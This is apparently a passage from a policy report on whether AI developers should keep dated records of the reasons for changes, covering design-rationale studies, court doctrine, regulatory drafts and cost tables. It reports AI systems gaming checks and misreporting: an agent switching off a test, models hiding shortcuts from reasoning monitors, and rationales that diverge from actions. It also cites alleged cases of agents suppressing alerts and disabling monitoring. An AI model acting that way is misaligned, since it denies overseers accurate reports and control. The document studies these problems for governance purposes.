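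The pace is also very different. A nuclear plant can go 24 months between summaries, whereas DeepSeek went through ten releases under one model name in less time. If an AI company reported that rarely, the regulator would mostly read about versions nobody used any more. But requiring a full evaluation of every edited prompt would probably produce a lot of copied text.

AI developers do have some advantages over the other industries. Millstone's staff had to walk through a power station to find out what was in it, while software can compare an AI system's files with the approved versions in seconds. A match wouldn't show that the system would behave as the documents predicted, however. A developer can also withdraw a bad prompt within minutes, so it could reasonably make some minor changes first and complete the evaluation soon afterwards. It can't do the same when it publishes a model's weights,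 because it can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

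## Are recorded reasons useful, and are they true?

Software researchers have tested more directly whether written reasons help people design better, which the FDA's study of recalls couldn't show. In a typical experiment, people adapt somebody else's design to changed requirements, and the researchers compare those who can read the original reasons with those who can't. Such experiments are rare. *Design rationale* (2008), a review of more than thirty years of research, found that many projects on the subject, and possibly most, had received little or no empirical evaluation.

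The experiments also assume that the reasons are true. In a real organisation, people may write down a reason that sounds better than the one they acted on, or have an AI system write one for them.

### Taking over somebody else's design

In 1996 Laurent Karsenty gave designers documents describing an earlier design and the reasons behind it, and studied how many of their questions the documents could answer. Sutcliffe and Ryan, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, put the figure at 41 per cent. The designers found answers about why their predecessors had made a choice and what the alternatives were. The unanswered questions included some about how the product worked, which the documents didn't cover well enough. Some later accounts say the 41 per cent covers only questions about reasons, which would be a weaker result. Either way, somebody who inherits a system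 needs its ordinary technical documentation as well as the reasons behind it.

*Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Cantone and Becker, 2006) tested whether recorded reasons lead to better decisions. The researchers gave 50 master's students in Rome an invented project, a hospital management system whose requirements had changed after its designers left. An evaluator who examines BankGPT six months after the edit would be in a similar position to these students.

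Each student reconsidered two design decisions. For one, the student had a document listing the goals, the importance of each goal and how well each option met it. For the other, the student knew only what the earlier designers had chosen. The students then met in teams of five to agree on a combined set of decisions.

| | With recorded reasons | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, individuals | 86 per cent | 64 per cent |
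| Correct decisions, teams | 67 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Average time, individuals | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average time, teams | 17 minutes | 19 minutes |

The improvements in correctness were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The analysis included only nine teams, so the seemingly enormous percentage gap between them amounts to six teams against one. Each team result also combined five related decisions, so one mistake may have been enough to make it wrong.

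The experiment's conditions favoured the documents. The researchers had prepared them for the experiment, so nobody had left out an embarrassing reason or forgotten to update a file. The format also scored every option against every goal. If a goal became more important, a student could raise its weight and add up the scores again without thinking much about why the original choice was made. "Correct" meant the choice that most participants made, which the researchers also judged to be the most useful.

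There is less evidence about working professionals. In *Documenting architectural rationale using source code annotations*, Dorado and Hurtado (2019) asked four software engineers to change a game similar to Connect Four. The two who had the reasons for its design as notes in the source code understood the design better than the other two, but they did not make the changes faster or more correctly. With only two people in each group, differences in skill could easily have hidden a benefit. Falessi and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which recorded reasons helped people predict the effects of a change, but only some of the improvement was statistically significant.

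Writing reasons down may also help the person who writes them. In *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture*, ten experienced software architects worked on a design, some using a method that prompted them to record their reasons while they worked. Those who used the method did better than the others, which suggests that the prompting helped. Architects who gave better reasons also tended to produce better designs, though that could be because good architects are good at both.

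But recording reasons takes time. In a training session for the Rome experiment, documenting one decision took 17 minutes on average, and updating the document after a change took three. *The value of design rationale information* reports two further experiments with 75 master's students, in which the usefulness of each kind of information depended on the task. Documenting only the items that people needed at least half the time could have cut the record by about half.

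This would be sensible for a team that maintains software, but it could be a mistake for an AI company that has to answer for harm. Most people who work on BankGPT would never need to know that hardly any of its test customers had an irregular income, but after the complaint about the unsuitable mortgage, this would be one of the first things the regulator asked about.

Designers may not adopt even a useful method. Sutcliffe and Ryan taught a notation for recording questions, options and criteria to about twelve designers at one company, then gave them fifteen minutes to plan a safety device for a gas jet. Nearly a third of the discussion was about the notation, for example whether a point was an option or a criterion. Eight months later, none of the designers had used it again. Their managers hadn't asked them to, and most said they had lacked an opportunity because they mainly produced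 new versions of existing software. Yet the Rome experiment suggests that old reasons are valuable in just this kind of work. The designers who would have had to record the reasons may not have been the people who would later need them.

### Writing up a design as if it had been rational

A rationale can help its readers without being an accurate history of the decision. *A rational design process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) describes an ideal in which designers start from a precise statement of what the software has to do and derive every step from it. Parnas and Clements argued that nobody can work like this, because customers don't know exactly what they want at the start and designers discover many problems only when they build the system. They still advised designers to follow the ideal as closely as they could, and then to fake the record by producing the documents that the ideal process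 would have produced.

Parnas and Clements compared tidied design documents to published mathematical proofs. A mathematician who finds a proof after weeks of wrong turns publishes a shorter, cleaner one, and nobody considers this dishonest. Parnas and Clements expected the documents to give reviewers something to assess, guide the programmers, and help the people who later maintained the code. They also wanted designers to list the alternatives they had rejected and explain why, so the documents were not meant to simply promote the design.

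The exercise can also reveal a bad design. According to *Rational design process*, a University of Washington lecture slide on the paper, a design probably lacks clarity if its designers can't produce a rational account of it even afterwards. A team that struggles to explain why its filter has two lists of banned words may realise it needs only one.

A maintenance programmer wants to know why the present design works and what would break if it changed. A regulator may also want to know what people did, and in what order. Suppose BankGPT's engineers let the assistant name a product because a rival bank's assistant did, and compliance staff read the test conversations a week later. A tidy account would describe the customers who gave up, then the test conversations, then the edit. This would help the next programmer, but the regulator would wrongly conclude that the bank had checked the suggestions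 before customers saw them.

The bank could avoid this by keeping its explanation of the current design in a separate document from the dated decision record. Staff could rewrite the explanation whenever they found a clearer one, but they would leave the record unchanged. The explanation may well include a reason that somebody composed after the decision, which does no harm as long as nobody presents it as the bank's reason for acting.

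### Judging an agency by the reasons it gave

American courts take a stricter view when they review decisions by government agencies. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation. The commission had relied on earlier court rulings, which the Supreme Court found didn't support its order. The Court would judge the order only on the grounds the commission had given, even though its lawyers could have defended it on others, so it sent the case back. The commission reached the same result with a better explanation, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

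The Court applied the rule again in 2020, in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*. In 2017 the department had decided to end DACA, a programme that protected from deportation some people who had come to the country as children, because it said the programme was unlawful. In 2018 a new secretary added further reasons. The Court refused to consider the new reasons and found the original explanation inadequate. As Brandes recounts, an agency may later elaborate on the reason it gave, but it must make a new decision if it wants to rely on a new reason. The Court explained that this requirement makes agencies more accountable and spares people who challenge a decision from having to respond to changing reasons.

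Parnas and Clements would let designers replace an old explanation with a better one, while the Court would not, because they are concerned with different questions. An AI developer deciding whether to keep a safeguard should use the best reasons available today, including ones nobody had thought of when it installed the safeguard. But a regulator judging whether the developer behaved responsibly when it removed a safeguard can't rely on reasons that somebody thought of afterwards. A developer can meet both needs by adding the new reason as a separate, dated entry.

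The rule can also deal with missing reasons. When an agency's explanation doesn't give enough detail for a court to review, the court usually asks the agency for a fuller one. A reviewer following this practice would have asked Anthropic why it dropped cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy, instead of guessing, as Williams and Freund had to.

But the rule mainly controls when an agency gives its reasons, not whether they are sincere. Officials who expect a court to read their memo can write the most defensible argument on the day they decide and leave out their real reason. Brandes makes a more modest case for writing the record at the time. A record made later may be accurate, but its readers can't tell it apart from a rationalisation.

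### What people write when they have to keep records

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals who managed, built or used algorithmic systems, and asked what record-keeping had done to their organisations. Fifty-eight said it had changed them, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. One wrote that colleagues had become more serious about documenting what was relevant. But 23 of the 100 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. (Some respondents may have reported both.)

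The most worrying answer described people who changed information in bulk so that it met their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. An audit trail that nobody can edit without leaving a trace, like the one Ojewale and colleagues propose, should expose these changes, but it would not reveal that a reason was false when somebody first entered it.

Not all of the 23 were reporting dishonesty. One respondent said some employees avoided the records because they weren't good with the technology. Others may have had reason to resist, since 47 of the 100 said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. One mentioned an "Orwellian feeling" that had left colleagues less active or depressed. An engineer who thinks managers will count her mistakes has a motive to write less about her doubts, even if the records were originally meant for a safety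 regulator.

The survey is weak evidence about AI companies in particular. Chappidi and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted those who said they had worked with algorithmic systems. The respondents came from 21 countries and from sectors such as commerce, finance and professional services, and most had five years' experience or less. Their organisations used the systems for purposes including hiring, purchasing and logistics. The researchers asked about the records but did not inspect them, so the survey can't show how many were false.

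Brandes did inspect some real records, though of a different kind. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that restricts a user's content or account must give the user a statement of reasons. Larger platforms also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion by November 2026. The form has one field for the facts behind the decision and another for why the content falls under the rule the platform applied.

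Brandes put the 396 platforms in the database in random order and took one statement from each until there were 25. All but two dated from 2 November 2026. In 18 of the 25, none of the free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Fifteen of those only repeated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but did not identify what in the item had broken it.

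A language model graded the statements using rules that Brandes had written beforehand. A second model reviewed the grades, and Brandes then checked them, but no other person graded the statements independently. The result also depends on what counts as a reason. One platform rejected a photograph for a "Photo Quality Issue", which the rules accept as a reason because it names a feature of the photograph. After reading about half the sample, Brandes tried a stricter standard that required a fact about the particular item, and 24 of the 25 failed. The one that passed named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but didn't use.

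Some of the other entries were useless. One platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another said it didn't know when the content was created, so it entered the date of the decision to be able to upload the form. Brandes had expected most of the statements to explain properly why the rule applied, and concludes that requiring a field ensures that something is entered, but not that it answers the question.

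The sample is small, and the statements that users received may have contained more than the public copies. Content moderation also involves far more decisions than AI development, and most of them have less at stake. But it resembles the small, frequent changes that developers make to prompts and filters. A company that required a reason for each of these changes could end up with thousands of entries such as "improves user experience", which would be true of almost any change and so wouldn't explain why a particular one was made.

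### When an AI agent made the change

An AI system could fill every one of those fields with a specific, well-written reason, but it would then be harder to know whose reasons they were.

Suppose the bank asks an AI agent to reduce the number of customers who give up on BankGPT. The agent studies old conversations, rewrites the sentence in the instructions so that the assistant can name a product, runs the tests and drafts a paragraph justifying the edit. A manager approves it that afternoon along with thirty other changes. The edit's purpose came from whoever gave the agent its task. Perhaps nobody at the bank knows what caused the agent to choose this edit over others. Only the manager can supply the bank's reasons for accepting it, and the manager may have had none except that the tests passed.

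In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) suggest treating an AI system as a "proxy actor" whose written rationale serves as its account to a forum. They mean this as a method for auditors and don't claim that the system is morally or legally responsible. This limit matters because, in Bovens's definition of accountability, the actor may face consequences. Punishing the agent would achieve nothing, although a regulator can fine the bank or question the manager.

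Brandes addresses this problem by treating the model's output as evidence and requiring a separate statement of who adopted it and under which rule. The manager might write, "I read the new sentence and accept it because a loan officer still checks every application." If the manager hadn't thought about it, an honest entry would be "Approved because the tests passed." That entry is short, but a later evaluator would learn more from it than from the agent's paragraph, because it would show that nobody had considered what the tests might have missed.

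Software can enforce some requirements on the agent's draft. In *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026), a language model writes the justification and a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to admit it to the official record. Every claim must cite evidence from an approved source or be labeled as an assumption for a person to approve. The program also checks that no required step is missing and that the claims don't directly contradict each other. The record must identify the model, the prompt, the documents the model retrieved and any human edits.

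These checks would stop the agent from citing a compliance review that never took place. They couldn't establish that the manager approved the change because of the review, and Moghaddam acknowledges that linking a claim to evidence doesn't make it correct. The design hasn't been tested in the field; Moghaddam supports it with an analysis of its rules and some worked examples.

Having a model write the reasons could also remove some of the benefits of recording them. The architects who were prompted to write down their reasons apparently designed better systems, but a manager who skims an agent's justification does little of the thinking they did. Engineers who can't explain their own design may also notice that it is muddled, which is the warning sign in the University of Washington's slide. That sign would disappear if a language model wrote the explanation, because it can write a plausible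 one for almost anything.

### Does the model's reason match the cause?

Researchers have doubted for several years that an agent's justification for a change describes what actually led to it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models, now several generations old, then often chose (A) for new questions where it was wrong, and their explanations looked reasonable but almost never mentioned the pattern.

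Nguyen and colleagues show that a developer can change the reasons a model gives by changing its training. They trained one version of each of three fairly small open models on everyday moral rules about fairness and cheating, and another version on reversed rules that favoured self-interest. They then tested the models on dilemmas, such as whether a personal assistant that discovers its user's secret should reveal it to the user's partner.

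The original models tended to give safety as the reason for their choices. The models trained on the reversed rules gave more self-interested reasons, such as avoiding unpleasant consequences, but they also used respectable phrases like "setting boundaries" to justify withholding information. In all three models, the stated rationale diverged systematically from the chosen action. Instructions in the system prompt could bring out or suppress these patterns. Part of the change may have been stylistic, because the reversed training scenarios were 2.3 times as long as the others and used a much larger vocabulary.

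Nguyen and colleagues argue that auditors can use a rationale even if the model composed it after the fact, because it reveals the model's priorities and they can link it to the training data. This is a good reason to keep the rationales. If an agent that used to justify its edits by their benefit to customers begins to mention only test scores, its developer should find out what changed in its training. But a shift across hundreds of rationales is much stronger evidence about the model in general than about why the agent made a particular edit.

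A developer can check an agent's stated reason for a single change by running the agent again. Human decisions can't be rerun in this way, including the one at a 2016 Boeing meeting that MCAS didn't need a redesign. Suppose an agent switches off a test and explains that the test kept failing at random. The developer could restore the original files, substitute a reliable version of the test and repeat the task twenty times. If the agent still switched off the test in most of the runs, the random failures were probably not the main cause. xAI's engineers did something similar when they removed lines from Grok's instructions to find out which ones had made it offensive. Rerunning an agent works only if the company has kept the exact model, instructions and files, so a good provenance record can help to check a reason as well as to locate it.

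### Grading the reasons

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well on a task without doing it properly. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent.

That didn't mean the model took fewer shortcuts. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so anyone who looked for shortcuts only by reading the reasoning would have missed a larger proportion of them. A model can avoid such a penalty by doing the task properly or by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning. If it leaves the shortcut out, it keeps the high score that the shortcut earned, so training can easily reinforce the omission.

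Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can still grade the work itself, and use the reasoning to find and fix tasks that reward cheating. But if it searches the reasoning for shortcuts and penalises only the runs where it finds them, it creates much the same incentive for the model not to mention them.

Companies need a standard for the notes an agent writes for other people. The safest things to grade are facts that software can check independently, such as whether a note lists every file the agent changed and every test it switched off. Grading notes on how careful or responsible they sound would mostly teach the agent to sound that way.

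Companies also respond to incentives, although they differ from a model in training. An engineer may record an awkward doubt out of professional pride, or because colleagues would contradict a false account. A company that lies to a regulator risks a fine, and old messages or former employees may expose the lie. Still, if regulators favour the companies with the most reassuring explanations, companies will probably write more of them. Regulators would learn more by judging the decision on its evidence and checking the record against logs, messages and interviews.

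Known risks are the hardest case. If BankGPT's bank writes down that it hardly tested the assistant on people with irregular incomes, it gives the regulator proof that it knew about the gap. The regulator can't ignore this, but it could be more lenient with a bank that recorded the risk and its reason for accepting it than with one that knew and wrote nothing. This works only if the regulator can find out some other way what the second bank knew. If it relies entirely on the banks' own records, the bank that wrote nothing will look merely ignorant and may get the lighter penalty.

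## Should developers have to keep a continuous record of their reasons?

Making the record compulsory is one way to deal with a company that writes nothing down. Developers would have to document the purpose, justification and known risks of their changes, link each change to the earlier reasons it relies on, and let an outside body read the record. Existing laws and codes require parts of this, mostly around release.

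The case for requiring a continuous record is good if developers only have to write a few lines about most changes and a full explanation of the most serious ones. The requirement would be hard to justify if developers had to write a long report on every edited prompt, or if regulators accepted a complete file as proof that a system is safe.

### What a continuous record would add

An approval can stop being valid without anyone noticing. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, describes a company that adopts a model to summarise documents and later uses it to rank or screen them. The approval and the risk register entry stay in place, although the use has changed. If the record had stated that the approval covered only summaries, somebody could have seen that it no longer applied.

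Monitoring how people use the model can't replace written conditions, because staff have to know which conditions matter before they can monitor them. However, a written condition does nothing until somebody reads it.

A continuous record would also let a reviewer judge small changes together. This matters because developers and customers can make a model much more capable without retraining it, for instance by giving it tools or more computation for each answer, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

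A plain list of changes and a new test of the whole system are mostly enough to measure the changes' combined effect, but a record of reasons can also reveal a weakness that several decisions share. Suppose three teams each accept a small risk because the same monitoring program would catch any misuse. Each decision looks sensible, and the tests go well as long as the monitor works. Somebody who read the three justifications together would see that a failure of the monitor could expose the company to all three risks.

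Supporters of accountability also argue that a regulator can only question a decision-maker it can identify. But companies may name a junior engineer, or an executive who knew little about the change. Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing about the ten-second simulator result. The record should therefore name the person who had the authority to refuse the change and list the objections that person saw.

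Records also preserve knowledge when staff leave. This is a good reason for a company to keep them, but a weaker reason for a law requiring them, because the company already benefits from knowing how its own product works. But the company doesn't bear all the harm when that knowledge is lost. If a new engineer removes a safeguard because nobody remembers what it was for, the people harmed may not be its customers.

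### Why not just test the system more often?

A system harms people through its behaviour, whatever its developer was thinking, so a regulator with a limited budget might prefer to spend it on frequent tests. Tests work even when a company lies about its reasons, and they can catch accidents that nobody would have recorded, such as the return of Grok's old instructions. This objection holds for minor changes that show their effects quickly and are easy to reverse, because a test and an automatic log entry are enough for them.

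This argument is less convincing for serious changes. Goemans and colleagues point out that a model's performance depends heavily on the software around it, and that the developer may not find the best arrangement before release. Testers can't try everything, but the developer's reasons can help them choose what to try.

Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may also optimise for a fixed set of test prompts while the system's behaviour changes elsewhere. Regulators could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by rotating the prompts or giving qualified testers secret ones.

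Outsiders also need permission to run tests. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause against competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. This protection would be worth having whether or not developers must record their reasons.

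### Paperwork and secrets

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a two-page statement in Germany's public lobbying register, clearly states the objection about paperwork. The statement doesn't name its author, but its register entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025.

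The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice expected developers of the riskiest models to report every six months on whether they were following their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks were adequate. In its comments on the draft, Microsoft argued that this would divert safety engineers and researchers to "redundant documentation". It wanted developers to update their reports only after major shifts in a model's risk profile.

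Twelve European digital associations also called the reporting obligations in the third draft too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. When the final version came out in July, the German industry association Bitkom (2025) welcomed its simpler text but still wanted less bureaucracy and clearer assessment duties.

Microsoft had a point about repetition, because a safety researcher who spends a week restating that nothing has changed makes nobody safer. But its alternative depends on somebody noticing a major shift, and a series of small changes may never look like one. The final Code partly met this objection by keeping a six-monthly update but letting developers skip it when nothing relevant has changed. Microsoft signed the Code.

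Microsoft also objected to describing each stage of a model's training or how its architecture departs from standard practice. It warned that such documents could expose trade secrets and create information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help somebody cause harm. Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft and Adobe, was more positive about the final Code, particularly its protection of trade secrets.

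These are good reasons to restrict who reads a record, but not good reasons for the developer to avoid writing one. They also count against collecting every developer's records in one government database. A list of a model's known weaknesses and the risks its developer accepted would be very useful to a hacker.

### Lawsuits and candour

If an engineer writes "we know this monitor misses some attacks", that sentence may later be used as evidence in court. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that American product liability law already allows internal safety reports as evidence of what a manufacturer knew. It also argues that a developer with AI safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them. It compares this duty to that of tugboat operators, who had to listen for weather warnings once radio receivers were available, regardless of industry custom.

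California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how such evidence can matter before any court has ruled. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September 2026 after the Hugging Face breach and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October. Bonta sued on 16 November.

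In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, as well as court orders to change the company's practices.

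*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that some of Bonta's material comes from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites the company's disclosure that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer could conclude from this that OpenAI should have published less.

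But Bonta also faults OpenAI for disclosing too little. He alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and that nobody can tell how far its violations extend because it hasn't been open about them. OpenAI replies that its response to the breach has been extensive and transparent, and that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Even if the court rejects some or all of Bonta's claims, OpenAI has had to defend both what it disclosed and what it allegedly withheld.

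The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* describes a June lawsuit over harm to users, especially children. The suit accuses OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company, and a compulsory record would preserve internal warnings of this kind.

A duty to keep records could leave regulators with less honest evidence than they have now if engineers respond by keeping their doubts to themselves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which deals with insurance for AI agents, reports evidence of a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies bury the findings of investigations after an incident so that nobody can use them as proof of negligence, and others lose the chance to learn from them. Unlike the other objections, this one could defeat any duty, because even a narrow duty would cover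 the most serious decisions, which are the most likely to end up in court. Nobody has measured whether engineers at AI companies would respond this way.

There is some reason to hope that a duty to keep records wouldn't lead developers to leave out known risks. Leaving them out would be illegal, so it would no longer be the safer choice, as long as inspectors sometimes caught the omissions.

Lawmakers could also reward companies for disclosing their own violations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour under which companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it can get reduced penalties or immunity, except for certain serious violations and cases of bad faith. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against giving blanket immunity to companies that obtain a certificate. Reduced fines also seem better than a rule that keeps the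 records out of court, since an injured customer may have no other way to prove what the company knew.

### Tidy files and urgent repairs

A complete record can reassure people about a system that has become unsafe. In Erpenbach's example, every document could be in order while the company used the model for a purpose nobody had reviewed. This is a decisive objection to any law that treats a complete record as proof of safety or as a defence against all claims.

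This objection doesn't defeat a law that treats the record as claims to check. Brandes notes that European law already separates whether an authority gave adequate reasons for an official decision from whether the decision was lawful. Similarly, an inspector who finds a developer's reasons clearly written still has to judge whether they were good reasons.

Microsoft also warned that detailed rules could lock in safety practices that are still changing quickly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives this worry some support. It finds no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, and most existing standards were written when AI systems did one narrow task. The survey doesn't cover record-keeping, so it doesn't recommend a format. A law could avoid much of the problem by specifying the questions developers must answer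 and letting them choose their methods of testing and analysis.

Urgent repairs need an exception. A developer should be able to fix a dangerous fault immediately and record the reasons for the fix within, say, two working days. OpenAI first reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt late on a Sunday night, and it would have been foolish to make users wait for a written report. The exception should not cover removing a safeguard because customers find it annoying.

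### Liability, whistleblowers and proof drills

Lawmakers could make developers liable for harm instead of requiring them to keep records. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes that a developer that keeps its methods closed should be held responsible for every reported effect of its model, and should have to prove that the model did not cause a reported harm. A developer could avoid this by registering its training and deployment practices with a public authority, which would assess them against a recognised standard. California's law on frontier AI creates no new liability for harm.

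Liability can compensate victims, and it lets the company work out how to be careful. A developer that had to prove its innocence would have a strong motive to keep good records, even if no law required them. But payment comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands. Reversing the burden of proof could also be unfair, because a developer may be unable to prove that a conversation with its chatbot did not influence somebody's bad decision.

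Whistleblowers can expose things that tests and files would not reveal, including false records. An inspector may have no reason to doubt an entry that reads "no objections raised", but a colleague who raised one knows it is false. Goemans and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the measures that don't depend on first measuring a model's abilities. But whistleblowing relies on somebody who knows about the problem and will risk a career to report it. Records help that person, as they helped George Galatis at Millstone.

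Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposes a more modest remedy in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. In a proof drill, staff have to reconstruct one recent case from their records within a short time limit that depends on the risk. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some uses.

Suppose the bank's regulator picks one customer whom BankGPT advised in June. The bank would have to produce four things:

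- What the customer typed, what BankGPT answered, and what staff then did or edited, all with times.
- The model, instructions and important settings in force that day, with the approval of any material change.
- The main information that influenced the answer, such as the mortgage catalogue, and where it came from.
- Who was responsible for review, what they checked, how the system was performing at the time, and the reasons for any material change made afterwards.

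The bank could redact personal details as long as a reviewer could still check the evidence. If the bank couldn't assemble the file in time, Bouzoukas would treat this as a weakness to fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing.

A drill takes few resources, and a developer can't easily satisfy it with a policy document. It also depends on existing records, because nobody can reconstruct an unrecorded reason in 72 hours. Its one large gap as a substitute for a duty to keep continuous records is that it starts from something the system did, so it may never reach a decision made long before release, such as rejecting a safer training method. An inspector could fill this gap by also asking the developer to reconstruct the reasons for a change.

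### Three designs for a duty

| | File on demand | Two levels of record | Full record for every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer writes | Whatever it needs to reconstruct a case | A short entry for every change, a full record for serious ones | A full record each time |
| When | Within days of a request | Before the change reaches users, except for urgent repairs | Before the change reaches users |
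| Who reads it | The inspector who asked | Inspectors and chosen evaluators; the public gets a summary | The regulator |
| Main weakness | Reasons composed after the request | The developer may misjudge which changes are serious | Copied text and slow repairs |

The two-level design is the best of these, particularly if inspectors also use drills to check it. A short entry, which could take five sentences, would give the purpose of the change, why somebody considered it acceptable, any known risk, who approved it, and which earlier decision it relies on. A full record would add the evidence, the objections, the alternatives the team rejected, and the conditions under which the approval would lapse.

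Regulators would then have to define a serious change. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours should count.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do | A likely example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full | A new tool that makes a model much better at hacking |
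| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation | A new model behind the name "deepseek-chat" |
| Component | A change to prompts, filters, document retrieval, routing, tools, computation or the way the system divides text into tokens | Log and disclose it within a fixed period | The lower reasoning effort in Claude Code |

These triggers are a good start, but Abraham and Bucknall designed them for disclosure and testing, and none requires developers to give a reason. If developers had a duty to explain changes, they could write a short entry for the component trigger and a full record for the capability trigger. For drift, they would look for the cause before deciding how much to write.

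The list of components also leaves out the model's weights. A retrained model would need an entry only if a test detected a difference, so the GPT-4o update might have gone unrecorded if the test prompts didn't bring out flattery. Any change to the weights should get at least a short entry.

The developer also needs to compare each version with the last one it fully evaluated, because small gains can add up. Suppose the capability trigger for a new evaluation is a rise of 5 points on a hacking benchmark, and a developer makes three changes that each add 2 points. The third change brings the total rise to 6 points, which requires a new evaluation, but the developer would miss this if it compared each version only with the previous one.

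None of the three triggers would apply if BankGPT's bank stopped having a loan officer check mortgage approvals, because the software and its answers would stay the same. Erpenbach wants boards to treat a new use in a company's workflow as an event that may reopen approval, and to record each time whether the system still has the role they approved. A duty to record reasons needs a similar trigger, and the duty would often have to apply to the customer, since a developer may not know how a bank uses its model.

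### What 200 changes a year would cost

A hypothetical developer makes 200 changes a year, counting new weights, prompts, filters and tools. A full record of each change would take 20 hours of staff time, including gathering the evidence and an independent review, and a short entry would take half an hour. One employee works 1,600 hours a year. These figures are guesses, so the table also includes a lower and a higher time estimate for the full record.

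| Hours for one full record | Full records for all 200 | Full records for only the 10 most serious | The same 10, plus short entries for all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 hours | 50 hours | 150 hours |
| 20 | 4,000 hours | 200 hours | 300 hours |
| 60 | 12,000 hours | 600 hours | 700 hours |

On the middle assumption, keeping full records for everything would take two and a half people all year. Keeping short entries and ten full records would take less than a fifth of one person's time. A safety team of 20 would use an eighth of its working hours under the first rule and about 1 per cent under the second.

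A company with two safety staff could not follow the first rule, because doing so would take more hours than both of them work. The second would take about 9 per cent of their time, which is still a noticeable burden. Microsoft's objection is therefore decisive against requiring full records for every change, and it supports exempting small developers whose models pose little risk.

The time needed to keep the record depends mostly on how much evidence and review the law requires. The students in the Rome experiment took 17 minutes to document a decision, and at that speed a developer could record all 200 changes in about 57 hours. But the students only had to satisfy the researchers. An AI agent could draft the entries faster, though somebody would still have to read them. The 57-hour estimate also leaves out delays while waiting for approval, which could matter more to the company than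 the staff time.

The ten changes that look most serious beforehand may not turn out to be the most serious. OpenAI might well have left the GPT-4o update out of its ten, since the tests looked good. The short entries take little effort and help protect against such omissions. If an entry mentioned that some testers found the model slightly off, a reviewer could ask for a full record before the launch, or at least find the warning afterwards.

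### Reading and checking the records

Inspectors should be able to read the whole record, on the developer's premises if the contents are dangerous. Embedded evaluators could see what they need for their work, and customers could see the reasons for changes that affect their own products. A dated summary of each serious change would usually be enough for the public.

A developer could prove when it wrote each entry, without revealing the text, by sending the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry on the day of the decision. If an inspector later read the entry, a matching fingerprint would confirm that nobody had rewritten it after a complaint.

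A reasonable minimum for keeping the records would be ten years, the period the EU already uses for much of its documentation. The developer should keep them longer if people still use the system or if a newer one depends on the same reasons. If it used customer conversations as evidence, it could delete them much sooner to protect privacy, as long as it kept a description of what they showed.

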